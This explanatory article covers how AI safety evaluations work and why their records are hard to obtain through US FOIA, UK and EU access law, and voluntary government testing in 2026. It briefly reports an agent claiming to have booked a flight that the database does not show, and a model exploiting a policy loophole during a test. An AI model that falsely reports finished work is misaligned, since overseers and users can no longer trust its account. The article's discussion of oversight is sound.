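# Why AI companies' safety test records are hard to obtain, and what that means for checking their safety claims

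## What are safety test records, and who might want to see them?

Safety test records are the documents and data from testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. They range from a one-line score to the raw logs of every test run. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their frontier models (the most capable models of the day) and summarise the results in a system card, a document they publish with a model. Most of the underlying records are available only to the company and the few outsiders it gives access to.

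Companies act on the results of these tests. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company uses them to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, and the company adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Verifying a safety claim, meaning checking it against evidence the company doesn't control, therefore has to start with the tests.

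### What a safety evaluation is

An evaluation, or "eval", is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the simplest kind, in which a tester gives the model an input and applies a scoring rule to the output. Each test item is called a task, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader, which may be a few lines of code, a second AI model or a human expert, scores the attempt. The transcript is the full log of the trial, including what the model wrote, its reasoning, the software tools it used and what they returned. Many current models work as agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer, so their transcripts can be very long.

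Some evaluations measure ability (could this model write working attack software?) and others measure tendency (does it help when someone asks for something harmful?). An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Testers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the AI, and compare the results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has described such tests with novices and computer science undergraduates. The method is still new, and NIST, the US standards agency, has invited comments until February 2027 on an initial draft of its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the federal government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

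### One claim and the records under it

In an invented example, a company writes in a system card that its new model "did not give meaningful help with task X", where X is a step in making a chemical weapon. The figures that follow are also invented.

The sentence alone gives a reader very little to check. It shows that the company looked at X, and people can quote it back if the model later turns out to help with X. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, proposes three questions for any such claim: what exactly is the claim, what did the tester test, and what evidence connects the two? A reader of the system card can answer only the first, and only loosely, because "meaningful" could mean almost any amount.

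The sentence summarises a table of results. Suppose the company ran an uplift study with 60 volunteers, and 6 of the 30 who had the model produced a workable plan for X, compared with 4 of the 30 who had only a web search. From these results, a reader can calculate that the success rates are 20% and 13%, but that with groups this small the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about 12 points in favour of web search to about 25 points in favour of the model. The company did not find meaningful help but did not rule it out either, which few readers of the system card would guess. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a simpler example, in which a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, roughly the range of scores to expect on similar sets of questions. A rival that scores 87 may therefore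 be no better.

A reader who has the test questions and scoring rules can check whether the test measured X at all. The graders might have failed any plan with one wrong quantity, for example, even though anyone with laboratory experience would have noticed and corrected the error. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable model. It cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks, in which a model could fail for saving a script in the wrong place when the instructions didn't specify where to save it. Engineers have good reason to find such a fault in a coding test, because it makes their product look worse, but less reason to find one in a chemical weapons test, where it makes the model look safer.

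The rules also set how many attempts count. If a model succeeds in one try out of ten, a tester who counts single attempts will report a 10% success rate, while one who allows ten independent attempts at each task and counts any success will report about 65%. For someone bent on misuse, one success may be enough. Scores also depend on capability elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. A tester who does little of it will get low scores even from a dangerous model. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government AI institutes, includes advice on elicitation for outside evaluators.

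Transcripts show why a model got its score. If the model refused to discuss X in 20 of the 30 sessions, its low score mostly reflects the refusals, and it might still help a user who finds wording that gets around them. If the model answered every time and got the chemistry wrong, the score is evidence about what the model knows. The table of results looks the same in both cases. A reader with the transcripts can also regrade a sample by hand, which is useful because, as ISED notes, an AI grader that counts refusals may make systematic mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off, which the score alone could not have shown. Even a transcript can mislead, since an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a careful tester also records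 the final outcome.

Safety test records describe one exact version of a model. If a company tests a model in March, keeps training it and releases it in May, the results describe the March version. ISED asks evaluators to state the version, the settings and any standing instructions the model received. Readers can then check whether the company tested what it now sells, and other testers can try to repeat the work. Results for an agent also depend on the software around the model, because the test covers both working together.

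The last type of record is the emails, meeting notes and drafts in which staff decided what the result meant. A reader could learn from these whether the company set the bar for "meaningful" before or after it saw the 6 and the 4, whether anyone objected, and whether the company ran other tests of X that it left out of the system card. The other records seldom show these things. Guidance on disclosure leaves out such discussions. The minimum that ISED proposes covers purpose, method, model specifications, limitations and conflicts of interest.

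Companies also differ in how they run and write up their tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

### Who is asking

Journalists and members of the public can read whatever a company publishes and ask public bodies for records, but they have no general right to demand anything from the company.

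Independent researchers can do a little more, because they can test a released model themselves. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that some evaluations need no cooperation from the developer but that researchers will sometimes need access. In the invented case, a researcher with an ordinary account could question the May model about X. They could not repeat the company's test without its questions and scoring rules, and they would have no access to the March model.

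Invited evaluators get more access, on terms the company has agreed to. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats their work as additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Three of these evaluators matter most here, and two of them are government bodies.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a unit of NIST that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and became CAISI in June 2025. Its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses a longer name, but it made the May 2026 testing agreements while it was still called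 CAISI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and it tests leading models before and after release. It does not treat its tests as safety certificates or endorse any model as safe.

METR is a US nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It also reviews risk reports, in which developers make a case for how much risk their models pose. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses their models for free.

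This kind of access comes with confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, from public to restricted even within METR. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved may know an unreleased model's abilities, or even which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a code name.

Regulators, legislators and courts can sometimes compel companies to hand over safety test records. A regulator can demand whatever a statute allows from the companies it covers. Legislators can call witnesses and, in many countries, order documents for an inquiry. A court can make the parties to a lawsuit hand over evidence relevant to the case. None of them has to publish everything it receives, and a judge may seal commercially sensitive material.

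### Public records and company records

Freedom-of-information (FOI) laws give people a right to request records from public bodies. The US federal one, the Freedom of Information Act or FOIA, dates from 1966. The Census Bureau's *FOIA Request Process FAQs* lists those whom it does not cover: Congress, the federal courts, state and local governments, schools, and private businesses, organisations and individuals. (The states have access laws of their own.)

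Once a company gives a record to a federal agency, anyone may request the agency's copy under FOIA, and may get it unless an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential business information. But HHS, the US health department, explains that FOIA never requires a business to release a record directly to the public, even one it has already sent to an agency.

A private company owes the public only what a specific law, contract or promise requires. A statute may require it to publish certain documents, and a contract may allow an evaluator to publish findings. A promise is usually the weakest of these, because a company that has promised a system card with every model can often rewrite its own policy. METR is also private, so FOI law gives nobody a right to its files. FOI law does apply to CAISI and AISI, which belong to government departments, even though they see company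 records only because the companies agreed.

### How a record can leave a company

The first of five routes is voluntary publication, where the company chooses what to publish and when. It may have good reasons to withhold material. ISED points out that test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous, and that published questions may end up in later models' training data, which ruins the test. But *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) notes that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise.

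A company can also share records with an evaluator, such as METR. This lets more people examine the evidence, but the company chooses the evaluator and has a say in what the evaluator may disclose.

Sharing with governments has also been largely voluntary so far. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, but still had no permanent basis in law. Little of what governments learn this way has to be made public. UK AISI states that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

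A statute, a legislative committee or a court can require a company to hand over a safety test record even if it doesn't want to. The company's lawyers may still contest how much it must disclose and who else may read the record.

The remaining route is a leak, in which an employee or intruder shares a record without the company's permission. Leaks can reveal the internal discussion that companies have least reason to publish. But they are incomplete, so someone who reads one leaked email may have no way to find the replies.

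## Why does freedom-of-information law reach so few of these records?

A FOIA request for AI safety test records can fail because no agency has them, or because the agency that has them can legally withhold them. US courts give business information especially strong protection when a company shared it voluntarily and under a promise of secrecy, which is how AI developers usually share test results with the government.

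Under the U.S. Freedom of Information Act (5 U.S.C. § 552), an agency has 20 working days to decide on a request, or 30 in unusual circumstances. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. In court, the agency has to justify withholding the records, and the judge considers the matter afresh and may read the disputed records in private.

### What counts as an agency record

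FOIA covers "agency records" but does not define them. Courts apply the test from the Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), in which a publisher asked the Justice Department for copies of tax rulings that courts had sent it. The Court held that an agency must have created or obtained the material and must control it when the request arrives, meaning that the material came into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties. The document's author does not have to be subject to FOIA, so a company's test report in CAISI's files can be an agency record.

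The Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) shows how much this test leaves out. Private doctors and scientists had studied diabetes treatments with about $15 million in federal grants, and found that patients on the drug tolbutamide had a higher risk of dying from heart disease. An association of sceptical doctors asked them for the raw data, more than 55 million records on over 1,000 patients. The researchers refused, so the association asked the federal health department. The government had paid for the study and had a right to inspect the data or take permanent custody of it, and its drug regulator, the FDA, had relied on the published findings when it proposed warning labels. The Court still held, by seven votes to two, that FOIA did not cover the data, because the law applies only to records an agency has obtained, not to those it could have obtained.

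Justice Brennan, dissenting, would have asked how much the data mattered to public understanding of a government decision, and whether the agency had treated it as part of the regulatory process. He thought secrecy damaged democracy equally whether the papers were held by an agency or by a private body serving one. The majority replied that the government has a right of access to an enormous number of private documents, including those of every taxpayer and many employers. Officials may rely heavily on AI test evidence that stays with the developer, and under Brennan's test the public might have a claim to it.

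In this case, the FDA audited the study, copied a small sample of the raw data, and later released what it had copied. When officials copy a company's records, those copies can therefore become subject to FOIA.

An agency's possession of a document does not always bring it under FOIA, however. In a companion case, the Court held that notes of Henry Kissinger's White House telephone calls did not become State Department records when he moved them to his office there, because they never entered the department's files and the department never used them. Another body can also keep control of papers that an agency holds. The D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, ruled that Congress controlled only the parts of a document written by the tax authority for a congressional committee that would reveal the committee's request. An AI developer could lend files to CAISI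 on condition that CAISI return them, then argue that it still controls them, but it lacks the constitutional standing that leads courts to defer to Congress.

Agencies also don't have to create new records, such as an analysis they never made, to answer a request, according to FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*. However, files that a contractor manages for an agency still count as the agency's own.

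### How Exemption 4 came to protect business secrets so well

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets. It also protects privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person. The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption collects the main rulings. Courts define trade secrets fairly narrowly, as valuable secret plans, formulas, processes or devices used in making a product. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that information only about what features an airbag has and how it performs was not a trade secret. Results showing how an AI model performs look similar, though details of how the company trained it might qualify as trade secrets.

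Most disputes are about the broader category of confidential commercial information, and the courts have changed their definition of "confidential". In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information, or would cause its supplier substantial competitive harm. Information could fail this test even if the company had always kept it secret.

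The same court made an exception in 1992 for information that companies supply voluntarily. A campaign group wanted safety reports that a nuclear industry body had compiled from candid comments by power plant employees and given to the nuclear regulator. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a law reporter's summary, the court held that Exemption 4 protects any commercial information that a company gives voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. The rule protects reactor safety reports as much as marketing plans, and four of the eleven judges dissented, partly because it ignored the character of the information.

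In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, finding no basis for it in the statute. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments, and a grocers' trade association fought to keep the figures secret. The ruling "overturned over forty years of precedent", according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Commercial information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, objected that FOIA exists "to give the public access to information it cannot otherwise obtain", The Washington Times (2019) reported.

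AI test results shared by agreement fit this ruling closely. A developer meets both conditions if it tests an unreleased model, lets only a few employees see the results, and shares them with CAISI under a written promise of confidentiality. The agency then need not show that releasing the results would help a rival. Since 2019 the federal trial court in Washington has applied the customary-secrecy test to compulsory submissions too, so a developer would not necessarily lose this protection if a law required it to hand over the same results. When developers share records voluntarily, though, the agency can also argue that they will stop sharing if it releases them.

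### Where agencies and companies still lose

Courts expect evidence that information is kept secret. In 2022 a judge ruled that the Department of Agriculture couldn't rely on its own impressions of how an industry treated its information, because proof of secrecy had to come from the information's owners. The Department of Justice advises agencies to obtain sworn statements with specific facts, such as who has access to a record and whether they signed confidentiality agreements. Information that a developer has already published in a system card can't qualify as confidential.

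The government can also remove the protection in advance. Several courts have held that information is not confidential if the agency told companies before collecting it that it would publish it. CAISI could agree with developers to publish some results, such as its headline scores. But while testing remains voluntary, a developer who dislikes that condition can decline the test.

Requesters can also dispute whether the records are "commercial". In the nuclear case, the courts accepted that safety reports were commercial because disclosure could affect the fortunes of the power companies. But in a 2023 case about the names of contractors connected with federal executions, the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial in itself, and that the commercial consequences of releasing it are not enough. Other judges have refused to treat harm to a company's reputation as a commercial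 interest, and one ruled in 2021 that the government had failed to show that details of Volkswagen's compliance programme were commercial. A requester could argue that a record of a model helping with an attack is embarrassing rather than commercial. The agency would reply that the model is a product and its test results affect sales. The agency is more likely to win, since courts usually read "commercial" broadly.

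A case about the Boeing 737 MAX suggests how a court might treat AI safety evidence. After two crashes killed 346 people, a passengers' group asked the US aviation regulator for the documents behind its decision to let the aircraft fly again. The regulator refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2023. The regulator could withhold even some of its own comments, because readers might have inferred Boeing's information from them. The public interest in the documents was strong, but Exemption 4 has no public-interest test.

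### The harm rule and partial release

Under a 2016 amendment, an agency may withhold information that falls within an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. This requirement restores part of the harm test that the Supreme Court removed in 2019. The amendment did not apply in that case because the newspaper had filed its request before the amendment passed.

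Courts disagree about how much of the harm requirement the 2016 rule restores. The trial court in Washington has asked for "genuine harm" to the supplier's economic or business interests, a phrase from Breyer's partial dissent. The appeals court in New York also looked for commercial harm in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), where a science journalist wanted records about a drug's approval, and found that the agency had shown enough. A California judge held in 2019 that losing confidentiality is itself the harm. On that reading, the 2016 rule adds almost nothing to Exemption 4, because any release of confidential information would count as harm.

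Recent decisions on other exemptions support the stricter reading. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a ruling that a valid exemption does not justify withholding without "a more particularized inquiry" into the harm that release would cause. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit returned a dispute over an outside monitor's report on the bank HSBC to the trial court because the judge had not examined harm separately from the exemption for bank supervision. An agency that withholds AI test results should therefore have to explain what a competitor or attacker could do with them.

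The harm rule could be weakened by its exception for information that another law prohibits agencies from disclosing. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The Act covers the same information as Exemption 4, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, so officials can't release that information simply because they think the public should see it. An agency might therefore argue that the harm rule never applies to this information, but courts have applied the rule to Exemption 4, according to the Department of Justice's guide.

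An agency that may withhold only part of a record must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two. It must normally mark how much it removed and under which exemption. A large number of records does not always excuse an agency from this work. ASAP (2025), an association of access professionals, describes a request for about 7.8 million short comments that people submitted through a government app for reporting their health after covid vaccination. The health agency withheld all of them because many contained names and other personal details and it lacked the staff to check them. In January 2024 a Texas federal court ordered it to review the comments, redact the personal details and release the rest. Long AI transcripts would pose a similar problem, although deciding which lines could help an attacker takes more expertise than spotting a name.

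### Secrecy laws, internal advice and national security

Three other exemptions could apply to AI testing. Exemption 1 covers information the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Tests of whether a model can attack computer networks or help make weapons may well produce such information. Officials can't classify a result just because it is embarrassing, but judges tend to defer to agencies on what would damage national security.

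Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects from disclosure. A statute qualifies if it leaves the agency no discretion to publish, sets criteria for withholding, or names the types of material to withhold. A statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 specifically. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2025) lists the statutes that courts have accepted. Congress could bring AI test records under the exemption by putting a confidentiality clause in an AI law.

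Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a party suing the agency could not normally obtain. These include advice and drafts that officials write before a decision, which are protected on the theory that officials will be less frank if they expect publication. This protection for deliberations ends after 25 years. It generally doesn't cover facts that the agency can separate from the advice, so a table of scores is harder to withhold than a memo about whether the scores are alarming.

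None of the exemptions allows an agency to withhold information from Congress, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) points out.

### The company's chance to object

Executive Order 12,600, issued in 1987, generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information the company may regard as confidential. The company can object and explain why. If the agency still intends to release the record, it must tell the company in time for the company to go to court.

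When a company sues to stop an agency from releasing records under FOIA, lawyers call it a "reverse FOIA" suit. The leading example is *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), in which the carmaker tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports on the company's employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not by themselves require it, so Chrysler could not use FOIA to block the release. But it could ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, and argue that release would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

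These procedures give an agency practical reasons to be cautious about releasing records. A company whose cooperation the agency needs may sue if it releases too much, and agency staff could in principle face prosecution. A requester may also sue if the agency releases too little, but most requesters have less money than a frontier AI developer.

### One request to CAISI

In this invented case, a journalist asks CAISI for its testing agreement with a developer, the report CAISI wrote after testing the developer's new model for hacking ability, and transcripts that CAISI staff read on the developer's computers.

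The agreement is an agency record, since CAISI signed it and keeps a copy. Exemption 4 covers little of it. In a 2016 case about immigration detention contracts, a New York judge held that terms the government had negotiated and agreed to were not "obtained from" the contractors. A Washington judge took a different view of a royalty rate in 2002, because the company had supplied the underlying figure. CAISI should therefore release most of the agreement, including the clauses on what it may test and publish. It could redact an annex in which the developer describes its security systems or its plans for unreleased models. A clause that declares the whole agreement confidential would not change this, because an agency can't contract out of FOIA.

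CAISI's report is also an agency record, but Exemption 4 is harder to apply to it. In 1969 a consumer group asked the Veterans Administration for its tests of hearing aids. A court found that the exemption did not cover the results, because government staff had produced the data with their own expertise and equipment and only the hearing aids had come from outside. If CAISI wrote its own hacking tasks and ran them on its own computers, the journalist can make the same argument, since only the model came from outside.

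The developer would prefer a 2004 case in which the appeals court in California treated government inspectors' observations as information obtained from the company they inspected. The inspectors had visited a packing plant and recorded the weight, colour, sugar content and moisture of its raisins. CAISI's results would be more like those records if its staff had tested an unreleased model at the developer's office, with special access and the developer's own settings. The 737 MAX ruling would also help the developer if readers could work out technical secrets from CAISI's comments. The hearing aid case more closely matches tests that CAISI designed and ran itself, but it is a trial court ruling from before *National Parks*, and other judges need not follow it.

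Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The statute on these agreements lets an agency withhold results of the joint work from FOIA requests for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had the company supplied them. If CAISI had used such an agreement, it could withhold much of its own data even if the judge accepted the comparison with hearing aids.

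CAISI might also classify the description of a working attack under Exemption 1, and withhold its staff's advice to senior officials under Exemption 5. The journalist could reasonably hope to get the date, the model's name if it is already on sale, the general method and perhaps the overall scores. The exact tasks and successful attack steps would probably stay secret. From the scores alone, the journalist could report what CAISI concluded but could not check whether its tests were any good.

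The most basic obstacle applies to the transcripts. If CAISI staff read them on the developer's screen and took no copies, CAISI will say it never obtained them. The journalist could argue that reading them for an official test counts as obtaining them. In *Forsham*, nobody at the agency that funded the study had looked at the data, and the Supreme Court expressly declined to define what an agency must do to "obtain" a document. If CAISI staff typed the prompts themselves, the journalist could add that the agency helped create the transcripts. But *Tax Analysts* also requires control, which the Supreme Court defined in terms of possession. The transcripts stayed with the developer, so CAISI would probably win.

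The journalist would do better to ask for any notes, screenshots, copied passages and emails that CAISI staff made about the transcripts. Those are CAISI's own records, so it would have to search for them, explain any refusal and release whatever it could separate from exempt material. A developer can reduce the risk of disclosure by forbidding copying, but that also leaves the government with less evidence to recheck later.

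### The British and European rules

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 and the EU's Regulation 1049/2001 have similar grounds for refusal, but officials must weigh the public interest before using some of them. The UK Act applies to AISI, and the EU regulation applies to the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models.

| Ground for refusal | US FOIA | UK Act | EU regulation |
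|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interests | Exemption 4: no public-interest test | Section 43: public-interest test | Article 4(2): release if there is an overriding public interest |
| Information given in confidence | Part of Exemption 4 | Section 41: no public-interest test in the Act | No separate general ground |
| Security | Exemption 1, for classified information: no public-interest test | Section 24, national security: public-interest test. Section 23, information from or about security bodies: no test | Article 4(1), public security: no public-interest test |
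| Internal discussion | Exemption 5: no public-interest test | Sections 35 and 36: public-interest test in nearly all cases | Article 4(3): release if there is an overriding public interest |

For a developer that has shared test results with AISI, section 41 offers the safest protection. It applies when a public body obtained the information from someone else and releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The Act's own public-interest test does not apply to this section, but the public interest still matters because a court can excuse a breach of confidence that serves it. Under section 43, by contrast, the department must show that release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests, and that this harm outweighs the benefit to the public.

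As in the United States, the source of the information matters. In 2006 a British tribunal ruled that Derry City Council could not rely on section 41 to withhold its agreement with the airline Ryanair, because the council had negotiated the terms with Ryanair rather than obtained them from it. The same reasoning would apply to an agreement between AISI and a developer, and to AISI's own findings. The department could still invoke sections 43 and 24 to withhold these, but it would then have to weigh the public interest.

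The UK Act covers information that a public body holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf. It does not cover transcripts that a developer keeps for its own purposes, even if AISI staff have read them. A government department can also refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, so it could reject a request for every transcript from a large test without considering any exemption. Requesters can complain about a refusal to the Information Commissioner for free, so a challenge costs much less than a US lawsuit.

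The EU regulation applies to documents that an institution holds, whether it wrote or received them. EU citizens and residents can use it, and the Commission must normally consult a company before releasing the company's documents, unless it is already clear whether they can be released. For the public-interest test, EU courts expect applicants to point to specific circumstances that make disclosure necessary, and a general appeal to transparency is not enough. For some types of file, including those on company mergers, the courts let the Commission presume that release would do harm without examining each document. If they extended that presumption to the AI Office's investigations, an applicant would have to rebut it without having seen the file.

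## What happened when people asked governments about AI testing?

During 2026 the US government got early access to more frontier models, but it kept the rules for reviewing them secret. Senators and campaign groups asked to see those rules, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them under FOIA. In October the government replied that it would release none of the 30 records it had found.

### Five agreements and a missing web page

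CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced three more on May 5, 2026, bringing the number of developers to five, and had by then renegotiated the first two to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST said developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure dangerous abilities that the public version might refuse to use. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part.

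NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations counts all those CAISI had completed, whether or not it published anything about them. Its published reports included NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, and an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested that November. A third covered DeepSeek V4, which CAISI tested in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models. All three reports are about Chinese models that anyone can download, so CAISI could have tested them without an agreement. The agreements give CAISI access to models that the public can't use yet.

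The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page showed an error message on May 11 and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House responded when Reuters asked why. The text is available on NIST's website, but it does not specify whether CAISI may publish its findings.

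### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on "advanced AI" and security. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, sets out the main provisions. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests and thresholds for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". The order does not define that term.

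Agencies had the same 60 days to write a voluntary framework for developers, and the order did not describe it as classified. Under the framework, a developer would work with the government to find out whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer would first give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days. "Trusted partners" could then have the model before the general public. The order also called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE.

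Companies don't have to submit their models, and the order states that it authorises no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. An earlier plan had a 90-day review period. Participation might still be close to mandatory in practice, according to the summary, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

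That risk soon looked real. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led, within ninety minutes, to the worldwide suspension of its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau used an export power that, according to the complaint, no one had used before to control access to an AI model. A group of trusted partners, whose names the government has not published, regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The framework's text would help settle that argument, for instance by showing what happens to a developer that declines.

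### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction to pause. His office later became the first-named defendant in Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

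The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That would be a reason to withhold some details of a test, but not obviously every report. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

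CAISI still published some assessments. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), a 21-page report on another downloadable Chinese model, is dated July 8 on its cover, but it gives the company's market value as of July 17, so someone must have finished or revised it later. On July 23, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

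The report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, also contains a few of the government's findings on American models, which CAISI used for comparison. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

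Outsiders can check part of this, because the report describes each test, gives margins of error and explains how CAISI set up the Chinese model, which anyone can download and run through the public tests. The comparison with American models is harder to repeat, because CAISI tested their hacking abilities with some of their safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. Several of the other tests are private, including a set of 30 malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote to see whether models would refuse.

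CAISI's two July reports also give GLM-5.2 slightly different scores on ExploitBench. The first gives 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9, and the second gives 24% without explaining the change. The testers may have used different settings, or allowed the model more attempts or computing time. The gap is too small to affect the conclusion that GLM-5.2 trails the American models, but a reader would need the logs to find out what caused it.

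The Kimi K3 assessment gives less information about the American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. The text doesn't name those models, so readers can't connect the result to any company's safety claims.

In August, Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Department that some CAISI results "are no longer being published" (Khanna, 2026). The complaint was about tests of whether Chinese models manipulate content, for example by spreading the party's messages. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek warned of censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship or propaganda. Its sections cover general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking.

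By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also said that CAISI had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought the closer connection could bring the centre influence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

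The pause that the Journal reported in June appears to have held for assessments of new American models. "Stopped" is too strong a word for everything since June, though, because two reports came out in July and NIST published the centre's draft guidance on uplift studies on November 24. Neither July report assesses a new American model, and the guidance covers how to test rather than test results.

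### A framework that only companies have seen

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the early August deadline but did not publish it. According to the complaint, which cites the news site Axios, a White House official told reporters on August 3 that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies the next day. It was still unclear whether the text was final.

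Developers were already sharing models with the government before release. Forlini notes that officials worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the July 9 launch of GPT-5.6, and that Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Such a company can truthfully tell customers that the government had access to its model before release. But without the framework, customers can't tell whether officials tested the model thoroughly or whether a bad result could have delayed the launch.

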